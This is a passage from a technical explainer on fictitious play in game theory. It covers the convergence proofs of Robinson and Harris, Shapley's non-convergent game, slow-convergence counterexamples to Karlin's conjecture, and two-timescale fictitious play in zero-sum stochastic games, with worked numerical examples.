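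"Fictitious play converges" is a statement about beliefs, and it can hold while the players do badly. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* credits Fudenberg and Kreps (1993) with observing that convergence of beliefs is the wrong standard for coordination games. For instance, suppose two players earn 1 each if they choose different actions, A and B, and nothing if they choose the same one. Both begin as if they had already seen the other play A once and B one and a half times. Both therefore choose A, which brings the counts to 2 and 1.5, so both then choose B, which brings them to 2 and 2.5. They continue to choose the same action in every round and never earn anything. Meanwhile, their beliefs approach half and half, which is an equilibrium in which each would earn an average of 1/2 per round if they actually randomised.

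One remedy is to make the players randomise. Stochastic fictitious play, described by Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, does this by replacing the greedy reply with a smoothed one.

### Zero-sum games: Robinson's induction

To measure how far two averages $x$ and $y$ are from equilibrium in a zero-sum game, let $A$ be the table of Player 1's payoffs, with a row for each of its actions and a column for each of Player 2's. The gap (in full, the duality gap) is

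$$G(x,y) = \max_i\,(Ay)_i - \min_j\,(x^{\top}A)_j.$$

The first term is the most Player 1 could earn against Player 2's average play. The second is what Player 1's average play would earn against Player 2's best reply. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two players' average play forms an equilibrium. After ten rounds of matching pennies it is $0 - (-0.4) = 0.4$, and after 5,050 rounds it is about 0.02.

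Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the gap goes to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whatever the starting beliefs and however the players break ties. The proof tracks a score for each row and column. A row's score is the total it would have earned against all the columns played so far, and a column's score is the total that the rows played so far would have earned against it. Player 1 always plays the row with the highest score and Player 2 the column with the lowest. The highest row score minus the lowest column score is the total gap, $t\,G$, which is the number of rounds times the gap. The proof shows that the total gap grows more slowly than $t$.

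The argument is by induction on the size of the table. With one row and one column, the total gap is always zero. For a larger game, fix a small $\varepsilon$ and suppose the claim holds for every game obtained by removing a row or a column. Divide the history into stretches of $L$ rounds, with $L$ large enough that the claim holds to within $\varepsilon$ by round $L$ in all those smaller games. Each stretch then falls into one of two cases.

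If every row and every column has the best score at some moment in the stretch, no score can be far from the leading ones at the end. This is because a score changes by at most $a$ per round, where $a$ is the largest payoff in the table. Robinson shows that the total gap at the end of the stretch is at most $4aL$, however long the game has already lasted.

Otherwise some row or column is never a best response during the stretch, so nobody plays it. The players are then in effect playing the smaller game without it, and the total gap grows by less than $\varepsilon L/2$.

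In the last stretch of the first kind before round $t$, the total gap was at most $4aL$, and it has grown by at most $\varepsilon t/2$ since. Dividing by $t$ gives an average gap of at most $4aL/t + \varepsilon/2$, which is below $\varepsilon$ once $t$ exceeds $8aL/\varepsilon$. If no stretch of the first kind ever occurred, a similar bound holds from the start.

The induction also gives a slow convergence rate. Removing a row or column multiplies the waiting time by a factor of order $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns to a single cell takes $m+n-2$ removals, so the proof guarantees a gap of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$.

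### Harris's proof: a quantity that can only fall

Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, found a shorter route through a version of the process in which the players revise their beliefs continuously. Ozdaglar and colleagues set out the argument. Let $b^1(y)$ and $b^2(x)$ be the greedy replies, and let the averages move towards them:

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau} = b^1(y) - x, \qquad \frac{dy}{d\tau} = b^2(x) - y.$$

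Here $\tau$ is the logarithm of the number of rounds $t$, so a step of $1/t$ per round becomes a constant rate in $\tau$. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024) explain in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games via the Geometrical Approach* that in ordinary time the right-hand sides gain a factor $1/t$, which changes the speed but not the path. While the players' best replies stay the same, the path is a straight line towards that pair of replies.

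Suppose the current replies are row $i$ and column $j$. The first term of the gap is $(Ay)_i$, and it changes at the rate $A_{ij} - (Ay)_i$, since $y$ is moving towards column $j$. The second term changes at the rate $A_{ij} - (x^{\top}A)_j$. Subtracting,

$$\frac{dG}{d\tau} = -(Ay)_i + (x^{\top}A)_j = -G.$$

The payoff $A_{ij}$ of the pair being played cancels only because one player's gain is the other's loss. The gap keeps shrinking when a player switches replies, since the old and new replies are exactly tied at that moment. It therefore shrinks like $e^{-\tau}$, which is $1/t$ in rounds. A function like $G$, which falls along every path and stops falling only at the points of interest, is called a Lyapunov function.

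Convergence in continuous time carries over to the discrete process here because the steps shrink to zero, though it does not carry over in general. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that the discrete path then follows the continuous one with vanishing error, and the Lyapunov function rules out any limit with a positive gap.

This speed does not carry over to discrete time, however. Markakis and Santorinaios prove the discrete counterpart of the equation above. If both replies are still best after a step of size $\eta$, the step multiplies the gap by exactly $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 1/(t+1)$, the total gap, which is $t$ times the gap, therefore stays constant as long as nobody changes action. It can grow only around a change of reply, because a player keeps its old action until the counts already favor another one, and so overshoots slightly. In the matching pennies example, the total gap is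 100 throughout the hundredth run and about $n$ after $n$ runs. Those $n$ runs take about $n^2/2$ rounds, so the gap is about $\sqrt{2/t}$ instead of a multiple of $1/t$.

### Identical interests

In zero-sum games the gap falls, whereas in games where all players receive the same payoff, that payoff rises. Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* that beliefs approach equilibrium in every game of this second kind, with any number of players. The result also holds when players' payoffs differ, provided their best replies are the same as in some game with identical payoffs.

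The reasoning for two players is short. Let $u(x,y)$ be the common payoff when both play their averages, and let $g^1$ and $g^2$ be what each player's greedy reply would earn above $u$. One round changes $u$ by

$$\frac{g^1 + g^2}{n+1} + \text{an error of order } \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The gains $g^1$ and $g^2$ are never negative, because a best reply earns at least as much as the average. The errors have a finite sum and $u$ cannot exceed the largest payoff in the game, so the sum of the terms $(g^1+g^2)/(n+1)$ must be finite. Since $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, the gains cannot stay above any positive number. They also cannot keep rising back above one, because beliefs move slowly and each return would last long enough to add a fixed amount to the sum. The gains therefore go to zero, which is their value at an equilibrium.

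The theorem holds for the two players who collide in every round, since their beliefs do approach an equilibrium. But it doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In the climbing game of the previous section, if both players begin as if they had seen each action once, they both play c for 23 rounds. Player 1 then switches to b, and Player 2 does the same after another 150 rounds, once it has seen b often enough. Both keep playing b from then on, which is the worse of the game's two equilibria.

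This result relies on identical payoffs and does not extend to all coordination games. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, constructed coordination games in which rules of this type fail to converge. When players instead used rules that eventually discard old actions and include small random perturbations, they coordinated in the long run with probability one.

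### Shapley's game

Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave the first game in which the beliefs themselves never converge. Each player has three actions, a, b and c. As van Strien and Sparrow (2011) describe it in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, one player wants to copy the other, who wants to be one step ahead. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff and then Player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
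|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both to choose each action with probability 1/3. Let both start with a and break ties alphabetically.

| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Length of run | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | 1 | Player 1 |
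| 2–3 | a | b | 2 | Player 2 |
| 4–7 | b | b | 4 | Player 1 |
| 8–14 | b | c | 7 | Player 2 |
| 15–25 | c | c | 11 | Player 1 |
| 26–42 | c | a | 17 | Player 2 |
| 43–68 | a | a | 26 | Player 1 |
| 69–107 | a | b | 39 | Player 2 |

From the fourth run on, each run is as long as the previous run plus the run three before it, plus 2. For example, the run in which Player 2 has just moved from b to c ends when Player 2's count of c overtakes its count of b. The lead that c must make up is the sum of what a gained over c after drawing level with it and what b then gained over a after drawing level with it. These two gains are the lengths of two earlier runs. The 2 comes from the way ties break.

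In the long run, each run is therefore about 1.47 times as long as the one before and takes up about a third of all the rounds played so far. Runs also lengthen in matching pennies, but they are only about $\sqrt{2t}$ rounds long, a vanishing share of the history, so they move the average less and less. In Shapley's game, every run moves the average substantially. Player 1's belief that its opponent will play b is 62% after round 165 and 18% after round 565, and it keeps swinging forever, between about 13% and 59%.

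The players fail to reach equilibrium in this case, but both earn more than they would at equilibrium. They never land on a cell that pays both of them nothing, so one of them earns 1 in every round. Each player's average payoff eventually swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium.

Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, quote Shapley as saying that a game on which the rule fails "must contain elements of both coordination and competition". That fits the two theorems, which cover pure coordination and pure competition. How often the rule fails depends on the payoffs and the starting strategies. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran it on a representative game of Shapley's type from random mixed strategies and reached equilibrium about one third of the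 time. This weakens the counterexample but doesn't solve it as the title claims, because the other two thirds of the runs still failed.

Fictitious play converges if one player has only two actions, apart from degenerate cases. Monderer and Sela (1997) note one such degenerate game, with two actions each, in which play can fail to converge. Wu and colleagues proved convergence for games with three actions each, provided that neither player has a mixed strategy that leaves its opponent indifferent among all three actions. In Shapley's game, both players have such a strategy. *On the convergence of fictitious play* (1998) shows that play cannot in general approach a mixed equilibrium by cycling if both players use more than two actions in it. Changing the rule does not remove the difficulty altogether, because no simple rule reaches equilibrium in every game (a later section covers this theorem).

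### How fast the gap closes

Robinson's theorem came with only a weak bound on the speed of convergence. For a table of ten rows and ten columns the bound is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving the gap could take $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game, so that halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. Fictitious play converges no faster than this in matching pennies. The conjecture looked plausible because related learning rules achieve the same rate and the continuous version of fictitious play converges even faster.

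Half a century later, *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the version of the conjecture that allows arbitrary tie-breaking. The counterexample is a simple game in which both players have the same $n$ actions, and Player 1 wins 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. With suitably chosen tie-breaking, the gap shrinks only at rate $t^{-1/n}$.

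The construction builds the slow play for three actions out of the slow play for two. Player 1 plays its third action while Player 2 plays its other two, until all of Player 1's scores are equal. The players then run through a slow history of the two-action game on their first two actions, which adds that history's total gap to their own. At the end Player 1 has played every action equally often, so the cycle can begin again. Every cycle requires the players to break ties in exactly the right way, which players with a fixed tie-breaking rule would not do. In 2021 Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed that on these games the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ if each player ranks its actions in advance and breaks ties by that ranking.

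A weaker conjecture remained, in which ties break in some fixed way or never arise. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved it with a game in which each player has ten actions, the gap is of order $t^{-1/3}$, and no tie occurs after the first round.

Wang built the game from three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In one copy on its own, the players choose rock, paper and scissors in runs of $6k+1$, $6k+3$ and $6k+5$ rounds, and the gap after $9k^2$ rounds is $4/(9k)$, or 0.044 after 900 rounds. The total gap, which is the gap times the number of rounds, grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so it grows fastest at the beginning. Wang chose the payoffs between the copies so that the players move from one copy to the next, and by the time they return to a copy, its imbalances have largely cancelled. Each visit therefore adds to the total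 gap as if play had just restarted. The $k$-th visit lasts about $k^2$ rounds and adds about $k$ to the total gap. After $k$ visits, the total gap is of order $k^2$ and the number of rounds is of order $k^3$, so the gap after $t$ rounds is of order $t^{-1/3}$. The players use the tenth action only in the first round, to set the starting scores.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended this in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the gap is of order $t^{-1/k}$. Therefore, no fixed exponent $c > 0$ guarantees that fictitious play converges at rate $t^{-c}$ in all zero-sum games. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, and each step keeps the previous game intact and adds $2k+3$ new actions. One new action ends a long stretch of play in the old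 game, and the others restore the old game's relative scores so that another stretch can start from a higher total. After a prescribed first action every greedy reply is unique, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence. The paper also includes a formal proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

| Game | Actions per player | Order of the gap | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
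| Rock-paper-scissors | 3 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Wang | 10 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, $k=4$ | 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, $k=8$ | 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| Daskalakis and Pan, ties chosen | 10 | $t^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times |

These are worst cases, designed to be slow. Daskalakis and Pan ran preliminary simulations with ties broken at random, on their own slow games and on games with random payoffs, and saw behaviour close to Karlin's rate. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which features of a game guarantee that rate. They also leave open whether games without ties can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows, because their own exponent shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of actions $n$, while Robinson's shrinks like $1/n$.

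Markakis and Santorinaios speed up convergence by choosing the step size in each round that minimizes the gap, subject to a small minimum that keeps the process from getting stuck at ties. The gap then shrinks like $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the game. But a player has to know that the game is zero-sum to compute the gap, and an independent learner does not know this.

The gap can also be small while the players are far from equilibrium strategies. Brandt and colleagues give a zero-sum game with three actions in which both players should always play the third. Its advantage over the second is tiny, say $2^{-20}$. If both players start with the first action, they switch to the second and stay with it for about a million rounds. The gap after $t$ of those rounds is $2/t$, so after 1,000 rounds it is 0.002, even though 99.9% of play is on an action that neither player uses in equilibrium.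 Brandt and colleagues found a similar delay in a game with identical interests.

Results for continuous time look much better. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, proved exponentially fast convergence for almost every potential game and almost every starting point. In a potential game, a single function shared by all players tracks what any player gains by deviating alone. Games with identical interests are a special case. The exponential rate must refer to time measured as $\log t$, since an average over $t$ rounds can move by only about $1/t$ per round. In rounds, the rate corresponds to a power of $t$.

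### Close to the set of equilibria, never at a point

Robinson's theorem shows that the averages approach the set of equilibria. If a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, the averages therefore converge to it. If it has many, the averages might keep moving among them forever, and Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games they must.

Moon's smallest example gives Player 2 a safe option. The entries are what Player 2 pays Player 1.

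| | left | right | safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to play safe every time. Player 1 can guarantee itself 1/4 by playing top with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so it has an interval of equilibrium strategies.

Suppose Player 1's average has just entered the interval from below and Player 1 is playing top. Player 2's best reply is safe. Safe pays the same against both rows, so it leaves Player 1's ranking of the rows unchanged, and Player 1 keeps playing top until its average leaves the interval at 3/4. Right is now better for Player 2 than safe. After Player 2 plays right a few times, Player 1 ranks bottom above top, and its average starts to move back. Moving the average from 1/4 to 3/4 takes twice as many rounds as the players have already played, so each crossing triples the length of the history,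 and the swings take longer without getting smaller.

Moon's theorem holds for any zero-sum game in which neither player has a strictly dominated action, Player 1's equilibrium strategies form a full-dimensional region, and each of those strategies uses all of Player 1's actions. If Player 1's average starts outside that region, or Player 1 starts with no history, the average does not converge, however the players break ties.

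The edge of the region needs a separate argument, because the argument about passing through does not rule out stopping there. To stay near an edge point, Player 1 would have to keep using all its actions, and it uses an action only when that action's score is the highest. Only Player 2's departures from its equilibrium action change the ranking of the scores, and near an edge point they never reward all of Player 1's actions equally. A mixture of departures that did so would be a second equilibrium strategy for Player 2, which has only one. Every departure therefore adds to the imbalance, and correcting it takes further departures in proportion to all those so far. In every period, the number of departures would have to grow by a larger factor than the number of rounds, which is impossible.

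Games like this are exceptional when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, because a zero-sum game then has a single equilibrium with probability one. But real payoffs are often whole numbers or have some other structure, and Moon constructs examples simply by adding to any game an option for Player 2 with a fixed payoff just below the game's value.

A player who does not know the payoff table cannot check whether it has reached equilibrium. It also cannot wait for its own average to stop moving, because in these games that never happens. Moon leaves open what the player could watch instead. In practice the player may stop too early, because late in a long history the average changes so slowly that it looks settled over any thousand rounds while it is still moving from one end of the interval to the other. Player 1 loses nothing by stopping at the wrong moment, since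 every strategy in the interval guarantees it 1/4.

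## Fictitious play with states: two beliefs learned at two speeds

In a game with several states, a player must forecast its opponent's actions and estimate what each state is worth, because its current action affects which state comes next. A state's worth depends on how both players will act in each state, so the forecast and the estimates keep changing together. In *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) proposed a version of fictitious play in which each player updates its forecast quickly and its estimates of worth slowly. They proved that if both players of a zero-sum stochastic game follow it, their beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium, provided that play keeps returning to every state. The result is for the model-based setting, in which each player knows its own payoffs and the transition probabilities.

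A zero-sum stochastic game can be turned into one large one-shot game whose actions are the deterministic stationary strategies. The large game is also zero-sum, so ordinary fictitious play solves it by Robinson's theorem, but the solution does not carry back to the stochastic game. *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Leslie, Perkins and Xu, 2020) shows why with a one-player example. In state A the player can wait, which pays 0 and stays in A, or gamble, which pays 1 but leads with probability 1/2 to a state that pays −4 for ever. Take $\gamma = 3/4$ and multiply all payoffs by $1-\gamma$, so that earning 1 at every stage is worth 1 in total. Always gambling is then worth −2. A player who tosses a coin once, and then waits for ever or gambles for ever, expects −1. A player who tosses the coin at every visit to A expects −1.43, because sooner or later they will gamble. The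 same probabilities give different values because a mixed strategy in the large game randomises only once, at the start, while a stationary strategy in the stochastic game randomises at every visit.

### The rule

For each state $s$, Player 1 keeps a belief $\hat\pi^2(s)$ about Player 2's choice there and a table $\hat Q^1(s,a^1,a^2)$ with an entry for every joint action. The table gives Player 1's payoffs in the auxiliary stage game at $s$. When play reaches $s$, Player 1 makes a greedy reply in that game, choosing the action that maximises

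$$\sum_{a^2} \hat\pi^2(a^2|s)\, \hat Q^1(s,a^1,a^2).$$

It then sees Player 2's action $a^2$ and revises its belief for this state, as in ordinary fictitious play:

$$\hat\pi^2(s) \leftarrow \hat\pi^2(s) + \alpha\,\big(a^2 - \hat\pi^2(s)\big).$$

It also revises every entry of the table for this state:

$$\hat Q^1(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q^1(s,a) + \beta\Big(r^1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\hat v^1(s') - \hat Q^1(s,a)\Big).$$

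Here $\hat v^1(s')$ is the value Player 1 expects from its greedy reply in state $s'$ under its current beliefs. Player 2 does the same with its own table. Neither player changes its beliefs about the other states.

The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of visits $c$ to the state, so a player still learns fast in a state it has rarely seen. Both go to zero but have infinite sums, and the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ also goes to zero. With $\alpha = c^{-0.6}$ and $\beta = 1/c$, for example, the belief moves about 6 times as fast as the table after 100 visits and about 40 times as fast after 10,000. A player can also keep the plain average of ordinary fictitious play, $\alpha = 1/c$, if the table moves more slowly, for example with $\beta = 1/(c \log c)$.

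If the game has a single state, the continuation payoff is the same for every action, so the rule becomes ordinary fictitious play. With several states, the rule is still rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense. Sayin and colleagues cite evolutionary game theory, where preferences usually change more slowly than behaviour, as a reason for updating the Q-function slowly.

### One visit, step by step

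Suppose that in the current state Player 1's table is

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays top** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays bottom** | 0 | 1 |

and that it believes Player 2 plays left with probability 0.25 and right with probability 0.75. Top is then worth $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ and bottom $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$, so Player 1 plays bottom. Player 2 plays left. With a step of $\alpha = 0.5$, the belief moves halfway to certainty that Player 2 plays left, from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.625, 0.375). On this belief top is worth 1.25 and bottom 0.375, so top is now the greedy reply.

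Player 1 also updates the table. The entry for top and left is 2. Suppose this pair has a payoff of 1 now and leads with equal probability back to the same state or to another state that Player 1 currently values at 1.25. Player 1 values the current state at 0.75, using the beliefs it held when the stage began. The expected continuation payoff is $(0.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1$, and with $\gamma = 3/4$ the target for the entry is 1.75. A step of $\beta = 0.1$ moves the entry from 2 to 1.975. Player 1 revises the other three entries in the same way, including those for pairs that nobody played, because it knows their payoffs and transitions. In this one visit, its greedy reply has reversed, while the table entry has moved by 0.025.

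### When values and strategies jump together

The reason for the different speeds predates this rule. In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method for solving zero-sum stochastic games that repeats two steps. It first solves the auxiliary stage game in every state, which gives each player a strategy. It then computes each state's exact value if both players used those strategies forever, and uses these values as the new continuation payoffs. For a single agent this is policy iteration, a standard method that always succeeds, but with two players it can cycle, as van der Wal showed with a counterexample in 1978.

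A small game is enough to produce such a cycle. Player 1 chooses top or bottom and Player 2 chooses left or right, always in the same state. Player 2 pays Player 1 the amounts 3 (top, left), 6 (top, right), 2 (bottom, left) or 1 (bottom, right). The game then continues, except that after top and right it ends with probability 2/3. With $\gamma = 3/4$ and an estimate $v$ of what the state is worth, the auxiliary stage game is

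| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | $3 + 0.75v$ | $6 + 0.25v$ |
| **bottom** | $2 + 0.75v$ | $1 + 0.75v$ |

At $v = 12$, the entries are 12 and 9 in the top row and 11 and 10 in the bottom row, so the equilibrium is bottom and right. Playing that pair for ever pays 1 per stage, which is worth 4, so the method moves to $v = 4$. The entries are then 6 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row, and the equilibrium is top and left. Playing that pair for ever pays 3 per stage, which is worth 12, so the method returns to $v = 12$. It keeps alternating between 12 and 4 and never reaches the true value of 8, where the equilibrium is top and right.

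Shapley's operator converges in this game. Starting from 12 it gives 10, 8.5 and 8.125, and starting from 4 it gives 6, 7.5 and 7.875. It computes values only one stage ahead before the players choose again. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method instead computes the value of playing the current strategies forever. This works for a single agent because each change of strategy improves the value. With two opponents, one player's improvement is the other's loss, and the value of the new pair of strategies can be above or below the equilibrium value. In 1990 Condon showed that several natural algorithms fail even in simple stochastic games, where at most one player has a choice in each state.

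This cycle does not show that fictitious play fails, because fictitious players change their beliefs gradually. In the game above, gradual change is enough to avoid the cycle. If both players start at top and left and shift their strategies smoothly towards their greedy replies, always using the exact value of the current strategies, only Player 2 changes, and the value falls from 12 to 8 and stays there. But there is no general guarantee of convergence when the values update immediately as strategies change. Leslie and colleagues report that Perkins analysed this process in 2013 and could prove convergence only for sufficiently impatient players.

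### Freezing the Q-functions

Sayin and colleagues begin their proof by rewriting the table update with step size $\alpha$ instead of $\beta$, which introduces a factor of $\beta/\alpha$. This factor goes to zero, and the quantity it multiplies stays bounded because payoffs are bounded and future ones are discounted. The product therefore goes to zero, so the tables hardly change on the time scale of the beliefs.

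This restores the nearly fixed target that was lost when the second learner was added, because the drift in each player's target, which is proportional to $\beta$, now shrinks faster than the step size $\alpha$ that tracks it. A player's belief about its opponent in one state affects other states only through the tables, so in the long run each state behaves like a separate one-shot game played repeatedly with fixed payoffs. This step relies on the ratio of the step sizes and on every state being visited infinitely often, so that each state's beliefs have unlimited time to catch up.

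The frozen payoffs in each state need not be zero-sum. If they were, Harris's argument from the previous section would finish this part of the proof.

### Two estimates that do not cancel

Suppose the auxiliary stage game in some state is matching pennies, and that the two players' tables are exact negatives of each other. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, believes that Player 2 plays heads with probability 0.75. Player 2 believes the same of Player 1. Player 1 expects to earn 0.5 by playing heads, and Player 2 expects to earn 0.5 by playing tails. Their estimates of the state's worth add up to 1, although whatever happens one of them will lose what the other wins. Each has assumed that it will reply well to an opponent who will not reply at all. (The total is the gap from the previous section.)

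The players then use these estimates to update their tables for other states. If some joint action in another state leads to this one for certain, the next update of its entries adds $\beta\gamma \times 1$ to the sum of the two players' entries, or 0.075 with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 3/4$. The auxiliary stage game in that other state is now not quite zero-sum, and fictitious play can fail outside zero-sum games. The players cannot correct this because neither sees the other's table or payoffs.

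The discrepancy comes from the maximum in $\hat v$. If each player also kept a running average of its own actions, and valued a state by its expected payoff when both players follow their averages, tables that started as negatives of each other would stay that way. Sayin and colleagues mention this variant because it is much easier to analyse, but reject it as a model of learning because a player has no natural reason to form beliefs about its own strategy.

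### A Lyapunov function for games that are almost zero-sum

Fix a state and freeze the tables. Let $h = \hat v^1 + \hat v^2$ be the sum of what the two players expect to earn there, and let $m$ be the largest absolute value of $\hat Q^1(a) + \hat Q^2(a)$ over joint actions, which measures how far the frozen game is from zero-sum. When the beliefs move continuously towards the current greedy replies $a_*$, Harris's calculation gives

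$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \hat Q^1(a_*) + \hat Q^2(a_*).$$

In a zero-sum game the last two terms cancel, and $h$ decays to zero. In general they leave something no larger than $m$, so $h$ is always being pulled towards a number that is at most $m$. Sayin and colleagues therefore use the function

$$V = \max\big(0,\; h - \lambda m\big), \qquad 1 < \lambda < 1/\gamma.$$

The quantity $h$ falls whenever it is at least $\lambda m$ and $m$ is positive, because $\lambda m$ exceeds the most that the two leftover terms can add. So $V$ falls until it reaches zero and stays there. When $m = 0$, $V$ is Harris's gap. Also, $h$ is never below $-m$, because each greedy reply earns at least as much as average play would.

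This is necessarily weaker than convergence to equilibrium, because fictitious play may never settle in the frozen game. In Shapley's three-action game from the previous section, every joint action the players reach pays 1 in total, so $m = 1$ and the equation becomes $dh/dt = 1 - h$. The beliefs keep swinging forever while $h$ settles at 1. The function bounds the players' combined expectations but does not determine how they play.

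### The sum shrinks, and Shapley's operator returns

Let the tables move again. Adding the two players' updates cancels the stage payoffs, because $r^1 + r^2 = 0$, and leaves a rule for the sum $\bar Q = \hat Q^1 + \hat Q^2$:

$$\bar Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\bar Q(s,a) + \beta\gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big(\hat v^1(s') + \hat v^2(s')\big).$$

Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of $\bar Q$ in any state. By the previous step, $\hat v^1 + \hat v^2$ eventually lies between $-\lambda M$ and $\lambda M$, up to a vanishing error, so each update pulls $\bar Q$ towards a number within $\gamma\lambda M$ of zero. The argument needs $\lambda < 1/\gamma$ so that $\gamma\lambda M$ is smaller than $M$. With $\gamma = 3/4$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, so after enough visits to every state $|\bar Q|$ is at most about $0.9M$ everywhere, later at most about $0.81M$, and so on down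 to zero. In the limit the two players' tables are exact negatives of each other, although neither player aims for this.

This step relies most on the real game's payoffs being zero-sum. If the stage payoffs of some joint action added up to $d$ instead of zero, each update would feed $d$ back into the sum, and the sum would stop shrinking. Sayin and colleagues show that each player's table still ends within $d(1+\gamma)/(\gamma(1-\gamma)^2)$ of the fixed point of Shapley's operator for that player's own payoffs, where $d$ is now the largest deviation from zero-sum anywhere in the game. For $\gamma = 3/4$ the bound is about $37d$. With payoffs between −1 and 1, no two possible values differ by more than 8, so the bound is uninformative once $d$ exceeds about 0.21.

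What remains is to show that each player's estimate $\hat v^1(s)$ approaches the value of its auxiliary stage game. Player 1's greedy reply earns at least $\text{val}(\hat Q^1)$, since its belief is only one of the strategies Player 2 might use. And $\text{val}(\hat Q^1)$ is at least what Player 1's average play guarantees, which is at least $-\hat v^2 - m$. Putting these together,

$$0 \le \hat v^1(s) - \text{val}\big(\hat Q^1(s)\big) \le \hat v^1(s) + \hat v^2(s) + m.$$

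Everything on the right goes to zero, so the table update is, up to a vanishing error, a small step towards the result of Shapley's operator. Because that operator is a contraction, the argument that proved single-agent Q-learning converges applies here too. The errors shrink towards zero as long as play keeps returning to every state, since if a state's table stopped changing too early, its error would carry over to every state that leads there. Both players' Q-functions then approach those of the equilibrium, the gap in each auxiliary stage game closes, and the beliefs approach equilibrium strategies.

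Sayin and colleagues state their result as convergence to a particular stationary equilibrium, but their last step supports only the slightly weaker claim that the beliefs approach the set of equilibria. The two claims are equivalent if the equilibrium is unique. They can differ in Moon's zero-sum game from the previous section, which is also a one-state stochastic game. If the players start their tables at the stage payoffs and take plain averages of their observations, they make the same choices as in ordinary fictitious play, so Player 1's average can keep swinging across its interval of equilibrium strategies forever.

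The theorem gives no convergence rate, and convergence can be very slow when the tables are updated slowly. Suppose a game has one state, the beliefs are already right, and every table entry is too high by the same amount. Each update multiplies the error by $1 - \beta(1-\gamma)$. With $\beta = 1/c$ and $\gamma = 3/4$, the error falls like $c^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes $2^{100}$ times as many. A player can choose a larger $\beta$, such as $c^{-0.8}$, but then $\alpha$ must be larger still, so the beliefs depend on a shorter stretch of recent play.

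### Getting back to every state

Players revise their table for a state only when they visit that state, and whether they keep visiting it depends on the game. Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish four conditions, according to how quickly play can get from any state to any other and whether the players can prevent it.

| Play can get from any state to any other | Whatever the players do | For at least one choice of actions |
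|---|---|---|
| **in one stage** | all states recur for ever | no guarantee |
| **within a finite number of stages** | all states recur for ever | no guarantee |

"Can" means with positive probability. The top-left condition is the strictest and the bottom-right the weakest. Ozdaglar and colleagues also mention versions in between, in which one player can bring about the move and the other cannot prevent it.

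The guarantee fails in the right-hand column because greedy players may never choose the actions that lead to other states. A variant of the keep-or-send game from the first section shows how. In state 1, Player 1 can keep, earning 1 and staying, or send, earning 0 and moving to state 2. In state 2, Player 1 earns 3 whatever happens, and Player 2 decides whether play stays there or returns to state 1. Player 2's payoffs are the negatives of Player 1's, and $\gamma = 3/4$. At equilibrium, Player 1 sends, Player 2 returns play to state 1, and state 1 is worth $36/7$, or about 5.14, to Player 1.

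Suppose both players begin with tables full of zeros and Player 1 happens to keep on the first stage. Like the greedy single agent in the first section, it then keeps for ever and earns 4 in total. Unlike that agent, Player 1 knows every payoff and transition probability, so it could easily calculate that state 2 is worth at least 3. But the rule revises only the table for the current state, so Player 1 continues to value state 2 at zero.

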